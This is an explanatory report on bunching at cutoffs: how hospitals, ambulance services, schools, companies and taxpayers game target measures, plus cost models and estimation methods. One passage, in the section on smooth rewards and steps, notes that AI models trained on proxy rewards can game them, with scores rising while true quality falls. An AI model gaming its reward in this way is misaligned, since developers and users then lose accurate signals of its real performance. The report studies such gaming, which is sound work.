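# Bunching at target thresholds as evidence of how institutions game their measures

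## Targets with a cutoff and the cases that gather beside them

A graph of how long patients stay in English emergency departments shows a tall spike in departures just before four hours. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a British economic research institute, plotted the waits of 2011-12 and 2012-13 in *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, and found that more than 10% of patients left in the last ten minutes before the four-hour mark. Patients count as having left when they go home, move to a ward or move to another hospital, since any of these ends the measured wait.

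The cause is a government target, described in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019). From December 2004, public hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the share to 95% in November 2010. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs, and in later years their hospitals paid fines. The 95% standard is still in force, but the National Health Service (NHS) last met it in 2013-14 and reached only 74.9% in 2025-26, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026).

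The four-hour mark has no medical significance. Some patients need a few stitches and others need scans, blood tests and a specialist, so over millions of visits one would expect the times to form a fairly smooth curve. The IFS estimate of waits without the target is such a curve, with no bump at four hours. Economists use the term bunching when more cases fall just on the passing side of a cutoff than would fall there without it. The cutoff, or threshold, is the value at which a reward or penalty changes abruptly, and the passing side is the side that earns the reward.

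The technique of inferring behaviour from bunching comes from the study of taxation, according to Kleven's review, *Bunching* (2016). It works at kinks, where the rate of reward changes, and at notches, where the reward itself jumps. Researchers have since applied it to health insurance, mortgages and education. It can also provide a comparison when the usual ones are unavailable. Researchers usually measure a policy's effect by comparing places with and without it, or the years before and after it. Neither comparison was possible for England's four-hour target, because it applied to the whole country at once and nobody had collected systematic data on waits before 2004. Gruber and colleagues therefore compared the waits that hospitals recorded with an estimate of what they would have recorded without the target, which economists call the counterfactual distribution.

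### Proxies and reward schedules

A waiting time is a measurable proxy for what people want, which is prompt and competent care. In *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on New Zealand's hospitals, Hamblin and Shuker (2020) distinguish the measure from the target. An emergency department has to measure its waits to run safely, whatever the government does. A target is a constraint that someone outside the department imposes, using the measure to promote an aim, and it rarely expresses that aim directly. New Zealand set its emergency target at six hours to prevent inappropriately long waits, not because the ministry wanted every patient to wait six hours.

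A reward schedule is the rule that turns a measured result into a reward. It can be smooth, like a fee for each minute saved, or have a step at a cutoff, as England's did. Gruber and colleagues report that in 2011-12, a hospital that fell short of 95% in a given week owed a fine of about $300 for every patient who had stayed past four hours, against average income of about $140 per emergency patient. A stay of four hours and one minute therefore cost the hospital as much as a stay of nine hours. The rule had two cutoffs, four hours for each patient and 95% for the hospital's week. Interviews with managers, doctors and regulators suggested that the four-hour cutoff mattered more, and that hospitals simply tried to get as many patients as possible under it each day.

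Institutions may game a target even when the rewards aren't financial. New Zealand attached no formal payments to its six-hour target, relying instead on published results and informal pressure. Hamblin and Shuker report that researchers still found gaming at at least four of the country's district health boards. Staff moved some patients to "short stay units" that existed only in name, and stopped the clock for others before they had moved.

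### Distortion and gaming

In this report, distortion means any change in behaviour or records that the reward schedule causes, whether harmful or not. If a hospital puts an extra triage nurse on the evening shift because of the four-hour target, that is a distortion, even though it benefits patients. Gaming is distortion that improves the measured result without a matching gain in what the measure stands for.

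English ambulance services are a fairly pure example of gaming. Their target was to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English health service, cite an inspectorate's finding that a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The number of responses declined unevenly from one minute to the next where staff had left the records alone, but spiked at eight minutes where they had made corrections. This strongly implies that staff had changed the recorded times of responses that took between eight and nine minutes, which met the target without getting ambulances to patients any sooner.

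The spike in emergency departments is harder to interpret because it reflects both real improvement and gaming. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) estimate that the target cut affected patients' stays by 21 minutes and their mortality by 14%, and the evidence suggests that shorter waits explain the lower mortality. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients to wards. Many of the extra admissions look like gaming, since these patients used so little hospital care that the researchers called the admissions "just placeholders" in the 2019 version of the paper. They conclude that the policy saved lives at a reasonable cost "despite distorting medical decisions". Scrapping the target because the spike looked like proof of cheating could therefore have done considerable harm.

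Reported totals are no easier to interpret than the spike. The reported share of patients spending more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Bevan and Hood accept that reported improvements of this kind were dramatic but conclude that nobody knows how far they were genuine. They argue that an official who is told only that an organisation has met its target cannot tell which of four things has happened. Performance may be good all round, or good where the official measures it and poor elsewhere. The organisation may have met the target in a way that defeats the target's purpose, or missed it and doctored the data. Hamblin and Shuker think a mixture is typical, with gaming "gilding the lily" of a real improvement.

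Bevan and Hood describe a large class of "reactive gamers", who broadly share the aims of those who set a target but game it when they have a reason and an opportunity. Their example is a rule that family doctors should see patients within 48 hours. In many areas, patients then could not book an appointment more than 48 hours ahead, which helped doctors meet the target but inconvenienced anyone who wanted to plan. In the studies that Bevan and Hood collected, between 7% and 33% of health service organisations had gamed a target. Those figures are rough, since no one had audited the data systematically and much of the evidence came to light by accident.

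The general principle is Goodhart's law, which Hamblin and Shuker quote in its popular wording: "once a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart formulated the law while analysing the British government's attempt to control inflation through targets for the money supply.

### Three kinds of gaming

Bevan and Hood use Soviet history to explain how measures go wrong, which Goodhart's law does not specify. Soviet planners ran factories by production targets for some sixty years, and gaming was endemic. Bevan and Hood identify three kinds of gaming in that history.

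Ratchet effects arise when planners base next year's target on this year's result. A manager who expects to stay in the job then has a reason to hold output down, because a very good year only leads to a harder target. A sensible Soviet director therefore beat the plan by 5%, but never by 25%.

Threshold effects occur when performance crowds towards a target, because those who fall short are pressed to improve and those comfortably ahead can let their performance slip. English ambulance services tended to reach the required 75% and go no further. There were strong allegations that some met the target by moving depots from the countryside into towns, where more calls lie within eight minutes' drive, so that people in rural areas waited longer.

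Bevan and Hood use the term "output distortions" for meeting a target at the expense of something important that nobody measures, which is narrower than "distortion" as defined above. Soviet factories, for example, met their targets but neglected quality. One large English hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. According to the hospital's incident forms, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number is probably higher.

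Remedies for one kind of gaming can encourage another. Planners who try to prevent crowding by basing each organisation's target on its own past results strengthen the ratchet effect. Giving every organisation the same target avoids that effect but encourages crowding at the shared threshold.

One would expect a threshold effect to produce bunching, but other kinds of gaming can produce it too. A director who always stops at 105% of the plan because of the ratchet effect also lands just past a cutoff, and Bevan and Hood class the altered ambulance times as output distortion. The case of the eye patients is more troubling. A graph of waits for new appointments might show bunching under the limit, but it would leave out the people who lost their sight, because they were waiting for follow-up appointments.

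### Hospitals, schools and companies

Researchers have looked for responses to cutoffs in many institutions. The evidence from three of them is especially useful because their rewards, records and people differ so much.

A stay in an English emergency department meets the target if it is within four hours, so the surplus of cases appears just before that cutoff.

Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, American schools passed or failed according to how many pupils scored at or above a proficiency mark. This gave teachers a reason to concentrate on children near the mark and little reason to spend extra time on those far below or safely above it. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, found that reading and maths scores in Chicago rose among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest.

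A listed company meets its target when its earnings equal or exceed analysts' forecast. American companies have long reported earnings that just meet or beat the forecast more often than earnings that just miss it. The pattern may be fading, since *Winning is not enough*, a study of earnings surprises and the market's reaction to them, describes the jump in the number of companies at the forecast as disappearing.

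Reading any graph of this kind requires knowing which side of the cutoff counts as success. A hospital wait just below the cutoff meets its target, but a test score or earnings figure just below the cutoff misses it.

### Smooth rewards and steps

Developers of AI models also rely on proxies. In one common form of training, a model's answers are scored and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is a proxy reward, which according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) developers build from human judgements, the judgements of other AI models or programs that check the output. Some of these rewards are continuous and others are pass/fail. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a paper on training with graded scores, describes correctness in mathematics and code as the natural case for pass/fail rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on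 such training, compares the pass/fail reward to a cliff and the continuous one to a ramp, and recommends the ramp because small improvements raise the score. Continuous rewards can still be gamed, however. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that under heavy training a learned score may keep rising after true quality has begun to fall, a problem known as overoptimisation.

The British government had the same choice between a step and a slope. Suppose it had charged hospitals a small sum for every minute each patient waited, with no cutoff at four hours. Staff would have had some reason to hurry every patient along, and some reason to record any patient's wait as over before it was. The graph of waits would probably have had no spike, since each minute would have carried the same charge. Hospitals might have gamed this schedule less than the real one, or they might have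 gamed it just as much, but so evenly across patients that no graph of waiting times would show it. It is therefore unclear whether bunching shows how institutions game their measures in general or only how they respond to a step in the reward.

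## Predicting where a reward schedule will cause distortion

A small model shows why a step in the reward produces a spike and a smooth reward does not. It also shows that the two schedules can cause the same total distortion.

Suppose a pupil would score x on a test if nothing depended on the result. The school can raise that score by d points, but doing so carries a burden, such as a teacher's time or the risk of getting caught altering an answer sheet. The model sets this burden at kd²/2, where a larger k means scores are harder to shift. The burden grows faster than the shift. With k = 1, it is 0.5 for a one-point increase and 50 for a ten-point increase. Because the model treats time and risk alike, it can predict distortion but not how much of the distortion is gaming.

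### A reward with a step

Let the school receive B for every pupil who scores at least T, and nothing for the others. It has no reason to touch a pupil who would pass anyway. For a pupil below the cutoff, a shift that falls short of T earns nothing and a shift beyond T costs more without earning more, so the only shift worth considering is T − x. The school makes it if the cost, k(T − x)²/2, is less than B. Rearranging gives the greatest distance over which a shift pays:

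D = √(2B/k)

Scores less than D below the cutoff T rise to T, and all other scores stay the same. The graph of final scores then has a spike at T and an empty gap just below it. For hospital waits, the gap is just above four hours.

If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with T = 60, B = 50 and k = 1, then D = 10. In a district of 1,000 pupils, about 100 would have scored between 50 and 60, and their schools raise all of them to exactly 60. The average increase is 5 points for these pupils, or 0.5 points across the district. The cost is small for a pupil on 59 and almost 50 for a pupil just above 50. It averages 16.67 for the pupils who are raised, or about 1.67 across all 1,000.

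D grows with the square root of the reward, so quadrupling the reward only doubles D. Total shifting still quadruples, because twice as many pupils move and they move twice as far on average.

In practice, the gap above a threshold is rarely empty. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied Pakistan's income tax, under which crossing into a higher bracket raised the tax rate on a person's whole income, so someone who earned slightly more than a bracket limit took home less than someone who earned exactly the limit. Nobody who understood the schedule and could adjust their income freely would have stayed just above a limit, yet about 90% of wage earners and 50 to 80% of the self-employed in those ranges did not respond. Experienced filers were less likely to stay there, which suggests that many of the others did not know about the jump. The model's D is better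 read as the distance within which a response would be worthwhile than as a forecast that everyone within it will respond.

### A smooth reward

Now suppose the school receives b for every point a pupil scores. The cost of each further point is kd, where d is the shift already made, so the school raises the pupil's score until kd equals b, at d = b/k. This shift does not depend on x, so every pupil's score rises by the same amount and the whole distribution moves up without changing shape, leaving no spike or gap.

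With b = 0.5 and k = 1, each pupil gains half a point, the same average shift as under the step. The shifts match because a payment of 50 at one mark on a 100-point scale is worth the same as 0.5 at every mark when pupils are spread evenly along the scale. The funder also pays nearly the same amount. Under the step, half the pupils pass, so it pays an average of 25 per pupil, compared with 25.25 under the smooth schedule (ignoring the few pupils who would hit the ceiling at 100).

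But the shifting costs 0.125 per pupil under the smooth reward, less than a thirteenth of the 1.67 under the step. The smooth reward induces only the first half-point of shifting per pupil, which costs the least, while the step also induces the tenth point for pupils near 50.

Which schedule does more harm depends on how fast harm grows with the size of each shift, and the burden on the school doesn't necessarily show this. If harm is proportional to the shift, the two schedules do equal harm. If harm grows with the square of the shift, the step does about thirteen times as much. This could happen with early discharge, where sending a patient home two minutes early hardly matters but sending one home an hour early is dangerous. Other harms hardly depend on size. A falsified record may mislead a doctor whether it was changed by one minute or ten. If each altered record does the same damage,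 the smooth reward does ten times as much harm as the step, because it gives schools or hospitals a reason to alter all their records rather than a tenth of them. Replacing cutoffs with linear pay is therefore most attractive where large shifts are the main danger.

The model predicts a much smaller spike at a kink. Suppose the school earns 0.5 per point up to 60 and nothing for points beyond it. Only pupils who would have scored between 59.5 and 60 end up exactly on the mark, so the spike contains 0.5% of pupils instead of 10%. No gap opens below 60, because pupils from further down also move up by half a point. Kleven and Waseem compared jumps and kinks using Pakistan's 2008 tax reform, which let wage earners choose between the old schedule, with jumps, and a new one with kinks. Bunching disappeared where the reform removed a jump, and the new kinks produced at most a small, statistically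 insignificant amount.

### When nobody controls the final result exactly

In the model so far, the school can set a pupil's exact score. Teachers who mark the papers may be able to do that, but teachers who prepare pupils for the test cannot. If the final score is x + d plus noise (luck that the school cannot foresee), the school weighs the effort of a shift d against the improvement in the pupil's chance of passing.

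If the noise is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 10 points, one extra point raises the chance of passing by about 4 percentage points for a pupil expected to score 60. With B = 50, that increase is worth 2. The same point is worth about 1.2 for a pupil expected to score 50 or 70, and about 0.3 for one expected to score 40 or 80. The incentive now peaks at the cutoff and falls on both sides. The largest shift, 2 points, goes to pupils who would otherwise have expected about 58. Unlike in the version without noise, pupils a little above the cutoff also get help, because a bad day could put them below it.

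The average shift is still 0.5 points, but noise spreads the same total effort over more pupils in smaller amounts, which cuts the cost per pupil from 1.67 to about 0.35.

| Schedule | Whose scores shift | Largest shift | Average shift | Average cost | Graph of final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step, exact control | The 10% just below the mark | 10 | 0.5 | 1.67 | Spike at 60, gap from 50 to 60 |
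| Step, noise of 10 points | Mostly those within 20 points of the mark | 2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | No spike, slight tilt |
| Smooth reward | Everyone, equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | Same shape, half a point higher |

The spike disappears even though effort is still concentrated near the cutoff. Final scores around 46 are about 6% less common than they would otherwise have been, and those around 74 are about 6% more common. Among 1,000 pupils, that is a difference of less than one pupil per mark, which is too small to see in a graph. Somebody who looked only at final scores would conclude that the cutoff had no effect, although classroom observation would show teachers concentrating on pupils near it. With much less noise, say a standard deviation of one point, a blurred spike remains a point or two past the cutoff, since staff aim for a margin of safety.

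Data from schools give the hump some support. Macartney, McMillan and Petronijevic (2020), in *Incentive Design in Education*, estimated how teachers' effort varied with the strength of their incentive and found a hump-shaped relationship. Their hump is asymmetric, while the model's is nearly symmetrical.

The importance of control is clearest in New York's high school exit exams, an example used in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021). Scores once bunched just above the pass marks because teachers deliberately lifted pupils over them while grading. Reforms to the grading procedures in 2012 largely removed teachers' opportunity to do this, and the bunching disappeared. Pupils still had every reason to pass and presumably kept trying, but they could not aim for a particular mark by studying harder.

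Jagadeesan and colleagues also cite credit scores and restaurant ratings. Many American lenders used a credit score of 620 as the cutoff for their best loans, yet the distribution of scores in a 2003 dataset was smooth around that cutoff. Restaurants on the review site Yelp gain customers when their average rounds up to the next half star, and some post fake reviews, but the number of restaurants did not jump significantly at the rounding points. Jagadeesan and colleagues treat these graphs as evidence against models in which people respond perfectly. But the graphs would look the same if hardly anyone had responded at all, so they are not enough on their own to distinguish the two explanations.

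An experiment in Kenya is more informative because the researchers knew the rule and could watch people respond. Participants earned a reward if an app guessed from their phone use that they had a high income. When the researchers told them exactly how the app weighed each behaviour, participants tended to change in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. With only limited information about the rule, they often changed in the wrong direction. Unlike the perfectly informed people in the model, real people sometimes change their behaviour and still fall short of the cutoff, which is another reason to expect some cases in the gap.

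### Cutoffs inside other cutoffs

England's four-hour rule also has a 95% cutoff for the hospital, so whether a hospital gains by getting a particular patient out in time depends on how many of its other patients leave in time. Under NHS England's (2015) guidance for 2015/16, a hospital with 6,000 emergency patients in a month could let 300 of them overrun without a fine. It paid £120 for each further patient who overran, until the share leaving in time fell to 85%, where the fine stopped growing.

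In the guidance's examples, a hospital at 93% has 420 overruns, 120 more than allowed, and is fined £14,400. A hospital at 82% has 1,080 overruns, but the fine covers only 600 of them and comes to £72,000. Getting one more patient out in time therefore saves a hospital £120 if it has between 301 and 900 overruns, and nothing otherwise.

We can apply the cost model to these hospitals. Suppose that getting a patient out 20 minutes sooner costs £120, that the cost again rises with the square of the time saved, and that 250 patients would otherwise leave in the first 20 minutes after the four-hour mark, spread evenly. If the hospital were fined £120 for each patient who stayed past four hours, it would get all 250 out in time.

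The hospital at 93% hurries only the 120 patients who would have overrun four hours by less than 10 minutes, which costs about £1,100. This brings its monthly result to exactly 95%, the hospital's own cutoff, and it stops there. As a result, its patients bunch just before four hours.

A hospital at 97% is safe and has no financial reason to hurry anyone. It could even let another 120 patients overrun for free.

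A hospital at 82% does better financially to pay the full fine and hurry nobody, although it has as many patients just past four hours as the hospital at 93%. Hurrying the first 180 patients would save it nothing, because that would only raise it to 85%, where the fine starts to fall. Hurrying all 250 would save £8,400, all of it from the last 70, but would cost £10,000.

NHS England had just widened the range in which the fine mattered. The year before, the fine was £200 per patient but stopped growing once performance fell to 92%. The change gave hospitals between 85% and 92% a reason to respond to the fine again. It also weakened the incentive for hospitals between 92% and 95%, where D falls by a little under a quarter.

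Small differences in a rule's wording can change the shape of a hospital's reward. Under the 2015/16 guidance, the first overrun beyond the allowance cost a hospital £120, which created a kink at 95%. The 2011/12 rule that Gruber and colleagues describe was harsher, because a hospital that missed 95% paid for all its overruns, not just the excess. A hospital with 1,500 patients in a week could have 75 overruns without penalty, but the 76th would have cost it about $22,800. This jump is called a notch, and it gave hospitals close to the line far more at stake in a single patient.

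Few hospitals know in advance what percentage they will reach for the week or month, so early in the period nearly any patient might decide whether they meet the 95% target. Towards the end, the incentive should be strongest in hospitals close to 95% and weaker in those almost certain to meet or miss the target. If managers cared only about the fines, the spike at four hours should be largest in hospitals near 95%. The spike should also appear in the other hospitals if managers treated four hours as a rule for its own sake, as the interviews that Gruber and colleagues cite suggest.

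A reward for improvement can influence even institutions that have no hope of reaching the target. In March 2025, NHS England offered £150 million of capital funding to trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals, if they met or improved on targets for emergency waits. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM, 2025) found that several trusts near the bottom of the rankings improved sharply that month, one of them by more than 20 percentage points on the four-hour measure. These trusts were also the most likely to fall back steeply once the money was secure. The timing strongly suggests that they were responding to the reward, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from moving patients faster and how much from changing what staff recorded.

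NHS England's scoring rules for 2025/26 combine a threshold with a ranking. A trust gets the best score, 1.00, if at least 78% of its emergency patients leave within four hours. The rules score the rest from 2.00 to 4.00 by rank. If 101 trusts fall short, overtaking one of them improves a trust's score by 0.02, while reaching 78% improves the score of the best of them by a full point, fifty times as much.

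NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27* averages a trust's scores on all its measures and sorts trusts into four segments, which determine how closely officials supervise them. The boundary between the second and third segments is an average of 2.34. A trust with twenty measures and an average of 2.36 can cross it by improving one measure by one point, unless it has a financial deficit, because no trust in deficit can rise above the third segment. Predicting which trusts will strain to reach the target for emergency waits therefore requires looking at their accounts as well as their waiting times.

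### People who adapt to an algorithm

Computer scientists use the same structure to study people who adapt to an algorithm that judges them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well, so an algorithm that predicts success might reasonably count the books. Parents who learn this can then buy books that nobody reads to improve their child's chances of admission.

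Hardt and colleagues describe a game in which one player publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects each applicant, and the other sees the rule and may change an applicant's features at a cost. Acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as −1, so crossing the line is worth 2, and an applicant moves only if the cheapest way across costs less than 2. This is the step model with B = 2, though the cost can have a different shape. If each extra book costs the same, the distance people will move grows in proportion to the reward rather than to its square root.

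Whoever publishes the rule can anticipate how people will respond. In the example with test scores, suppose that pupils with a true ability of 60 or more deserve to pass, and that raising a score takes effort from the pupil. If the examiner sets the published mark at 70, everyone with an ability between 60 and 70 finds it worthwhile to raise their score to 70, and nobody below 60 does. The pupils who pass are then exactly those who deserve to, even though the graph of scores has a large spike at 70 and a gap below it. Bunching therefore shows that people have moved to the cutoff, but not that the wrong people are passing.

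This accuracy places a burden on pupils who already deserve to pass. Those between 60 and 70 spend an average of 16.67 each to prove that they do, or about 4.2 when averaged over all deserving pupils. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, designers who assume perfect responses set the strictest cutoffs and so impose the largest such burden. If many pupils would not respond, a cutoff of 70 also fails some who deserve to pass. *Beyond Rational Illusion*, a 2026 paper on more realistic behaviour, gives one reason why they might not, which is that people who are especially averse to losses may decline to make a change even when the expected gain exceeds the cost.

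The gap can also make a cutoff unstable. Suppose that some pupils adapt and others never do, and that an examiner keeps resetting the mark to fit the latest results. Those who adapt have left the gap below 70, so only pupils who don't adapt remain in it, and most of them deserve to pass. The examiner therefore lowers the mark, but undeserving pupils can then reach it, and the examiner has to raise it again. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that this cycle never settles, however small the share of people who don't adapt.

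None of these versions separates gaming from real improvement. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) separates them by modeling a choice between manipulation, which takes little effort but may fail, and improvement, which takes more effort but is more dependable. In every equilibrium, people close to the cutoff choose manipulation. When improvement takes moderate effort, some people further away prefer it, but it takes too much effort for those furthest away. The model therefore predicts that gaming will be most common among cases that started just short of the cutoff. A graph of final results cannot identify these cases, because cases that started much further away can end up in the same place.

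## Measuring the excess beside a cutoff

Researchers cannot observe the counterfactual distribution, the one that would exist without the cutoff. To measure bunching, they have to estimate it from cases farther from the cutoff, assuming that the cutoff affects only the cases near it.

### From a graph to a number

*Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* (Marx 2024) describes the standard procedure, which uses the bin counts in a graph as data for a regression. The researcher divides a measure, such as income or waiting time, into narrow bins and plots the number of cases in each. The researcher then chooses a window around the cutoff, wide enough to include every bin that the cutoff seems to have disturbed, fits a smooth curve to the bins outside the window, and extends the curve across it. The extended curve estimates the counterfactual distribution. Excess mass is the surplus of cases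 above the curve on the passing side, and missing mass is the shortage below it on the failing side.

In symbols, the regression is

C_j = β₀ + β₁z_j + β₂z_j² + … + β_p z_j^p + Σ γ_i·1[j = i] + ε_j

C_j is the number of cases in bin j, z_j is that bin's distance from the cutoff, and ε_j is random variation. The terms with β make up the curve, a polynomial of order p. The sum runs over the bins inside the window and gives each its own term, γ_i. Those bins therefore don't influence the curve, and γ_i is the difference between the count in bin i and the height of the curve there. The excess mass is the sum of the γs on the passing side, and the missing mass is the sum on the failing side with its sign reversed.

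Marx applies this to American charities, which can file a simpler tax return if their income is below a limit. The analysis uses $1,000 bins, a cubic curve, and a window from $80,000 to $130,000.

In an invented example, a permit office earns a fee for each application it decides within 30 days. Outside the window, every one-day bin holds 100 applications, so the curve is a flat line at 100.

| Passing side | Applications | Difference from 100 | Failing side | Applications | Difference from 100 |
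|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 25 | 100 | 0 | Day 31 | 40 | −60 |
| Day 26 | 100 | 0 | Day 32 | 50 | −50 |
| Day 27 | 110 | +10 | Day 33 | 60 | −40 |
| Day 28 | 120 | +20 | Day 34 | 70 | −30 |
| Day 29 | 150 | +50 | Day 35 | 85 | −15 |
| Day 30 | 220 | +120 | Day 36 | 95 | −5 |
| Total | 800 | +200 | Total | 400 | −200 |

The excess and missing masses are both 200 applications. Because this number depends on how busy the office is, researchers usually divide it by the height of the curve. Here that gives two, meaning the excess equals the number of applications that would normally fall in two one-day bins. From the table, the missing applications would have been decided on day 32.5 on average, and the extra ones were decided on day 29.4. If nothing else moved, the limit led the office to make about 200 decisions roughly three days earlier than it otherwise would have.

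This estimate is correct only if daily decisions would have followed the flat line without the limit. If a planning committee considers most applications in their fourth week, it might have produced 100 extra decisions between days 25 and 30 even without the limit. The counterfactual for those six days would then be 700, not 600, and the excess would be only 100. This hump does not show up in the regression because it lies entirely inside the window.

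Comparing the excess with the missing mass may not reveal the mistake. It does if the office would still have decided 100 applications a day from day 31 onwards, because 200 missing cases then don't match an excess of 100. But the committee's extra decisions may concern applications that would otherwise have finished between days 31 and 36. The counterfactual on the failing side is then 500, and the missing mass is also 100. The two sides therefore balance with either the flat line or the correct counterfactual, and a researcher who assumed the flat line would not see from this comparison that they had doubled the effect of the limit.

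### Kinks and notches

Income tax shows the difference between a kink and a notch. Suppose people pay 20% on income up to $50,000. If the rate on every further dollar is 40%, there is a kink at $50,000. Someone who crosses it keeps 60 cents of the next dollar instead of 80, but their total tax doesn't jump. If the rate instead stays at 20% and anyone who earns more than $50,000 owes an extra $1,000, there is a notch. Someone who earns $50,500 then takes home less than someone who earns $50,000, and only breaks even at $51,250.

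As in the school model, a notch moves only the people within a limited distance of it, while a kink moves everyone on one side and leaves no gap. Matching excess with missing mass, as the permit example does, therefore makes sense for a notch but not for a kink.

Emmanuel Saez (2010) used bunching at kinks in the American income tax to estimate an elasticity, the percentage by which people's reported income rises when the share they keep of each extra dollar rises by 1%. The larger the elasticity, the further people will move to reach a kink and the more of them should gather there. According to *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, 2020), Saez calculated the elasticity by in effect drawing a straight line between the heights of the distribution on either side of the kink. Chetty and colleagues (2011) replaced the straight line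 with a polynomial in a study of Danish tax records.

Kleven and Waseem extended the method to notches in their study of Pakistan's income tax. The lecture slides *PhD course bunching* explain that the share of people who stay just above a notch, where nobody gains by staying, can be used to estimate how many are unable or unwilling to respond. For the permit office, suppose staff moved every application they could hurry out of day 31. The 40 that remain then imply that staff could hurry only 60% of applications. The 200 that moved are therefore 60% of the applications in a wider range, which gives a reach of 3.3 days (200 divided by 60 a day) instead of 2.

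In his 2016 review, Kleven listed applications of bunching methods to social insurance, regulation and private-sector prices, and to reference points that people adopt without any change in their financial incentives. Administrative records made much of this work possible, because a spike a few dollars wide is invisible in a small survey.

### Testing for a jump

A density test is simpler because it requires no curve across the window. The researcher estimates the height of the distribution just below and just above the cutoff, estimating each from the data on its own side, and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The permit office decided 220 applications on day 30 and 40 on day 31. If the counts varied only by chance, the standard deviation of the difference would be about 16, so a difference of 180 is overwhelming evidence of a jump.

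The size of the jump can differ from the number of cases that moved. If the office had aimed for day 28 to be safe, it might have moved 200 applications while leaving similar counts on days 30 and 31. Bunching around a kink can also be symmetrical. If three bins before a kink hold 100, 120 and 150 cases and the three after it hold 150, 120 and 100, the excess over a baseline of 100 per bin is 140, but there is no jump. Conversely, a committee that always met on day 30 would create a jump even if nobody cared about the limit. A density test can show whether the distribution breaks at the cutoff, but a researcher who wants to know how many cases moved has to estimate the counterfactual.

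### What the size of a spike leaves open

How many cases institutions moved is a separate question from how far they were willing to move them. That distance matters where large shifts do the most harm, and for predicting the effect of a larger reward.

Suppose the permit office no longer loses a fee after day 30 but pays a fine for each day beyond it. This is a kink. The office speeds up all late applications by up to D days, and stops at day 30 with any that would have taken between 30 and 30 + D days. The number of applications in the spike is

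B = ∫ h₀(x) dx, from T to T + D

where T is the cutoff and h₀ is the height of the counterfactual distribution. If the spike contains 200 extra applications and h₀ is 100 a day, D is two days. If 200 applications a day would have finished in that stretch, D is only one day. If 50 a day would have finished there, it is four. The data can't settle which is right, because every application from that stretch is now in the spike. Later applications are no help either, since they have all moved by the same unknown D.

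Blomquist and colleagues prove this in general. For any positive elasticity, they can construct a smooth distribution of preferences that reproduces the observed incomes exactly, and they illustrate this with elasticities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 that all produce the same graph. There is one equation with two unknowns, the size of the response and the shape of the distribution hidden by the spike. A spike at a kink still proves that the elasticity is above zero, provided incomes would otherwise have followed a smooth distribution.

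Saez and Kleven argued that drawing a straight line across a small kink should do little harm, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough interval. Blomquist and colleagues call this circular. The length of the interval depends on the elasticity, so a researcher can't know that the interval is short without already knowing roughly how strongly people respond. The objection is logically sound, but it matters less where other evidence, such as from an earlier reform, limits how large the response could be.

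Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, agree about kinks but argue that a notch can reveal the size of the response because it leaves a gap in the distribution. In the model of the previous section, a step in the reward empties the distribution out to a distance D beyond the cutoff, so a researcher could read D off the graph without knowing anything about the cases that used to be there. Bertanha and colleagues prove the equivalent result for taxpayers, whatever the distribution of their abilities, assuming that everyone has the same elasticity, that it is constant at all incomes, and that people can choose their incomes exactly.

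When Blomquist and colleagues write that bunching at a notch is uninformative about the elasticity, they are describing the height of the spike. Bertanha and colleagues rely on the width of the gap, so the two claims do not contradict each other. Blomquist and colleagues accept that the gap would identify the elasticity under those assumptions about preferences. They object that the result depends heavily on those assumptions and that real data rarely contain gaps. The objection seems decisive in most cases that matter here. The permit office, for example, still decided 40 applications on day 31, and counts only gradually returned to normal by about day 37, so there is no edge from which to measure D.

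Goff (2022), in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, offers a way to diagnose why there is no gap beyond a cutoff. If cases gather exactly at the cutoff, people who would otherwise have landed in the same place probably differ in how much they gain from moving. If the spike is also blurred, which is more common, people probably make mistakes or cannot control their results precisely.

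### Bounds instead of a single answer

When the data don't determine a single elasticity, researchers can report the range compatible with a weaker assumption. Bertanha and colleagues limit how steeply the hidden part of the distribution can rise or fall. Under a strict limit the hidden part must be nearly straight, and loosening the limit allows taller peaks and deeper valleys, which widens the range of possible responses. They suggest trying a series of limits, up to at least the steepest slope visible outside the spike.

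For self-employed married Americans, the straight-line method gives an elasticity of 0.77. Bertanha and colleagues, using what they consider a conservative limit on the slope, can say only that it is at least 0.48. Under a formula from earlier work by Saez, the best top tax rate would be 37% if the elasticity were 0.77 and 48% if it were 0.48. Estimates for unmarried self-employed people barely changed with the method.

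Goff instead restricts the general shape of the distribution. If we assume only that it declines through the hidden stretch, which is often plausible for high incomes, we can calculate a minimum response but no maximum. A stronger assumption, which rules out some kinds of sharp peaks and dips, gives both. Goff tested it on graphs from 27 published papers, most of which included a comparison distribution, such as incomes before the cutoff existed. The assumption usually held, but most violations were in measures other than money, which is somewhat worrying for research on waiting times and test scores.

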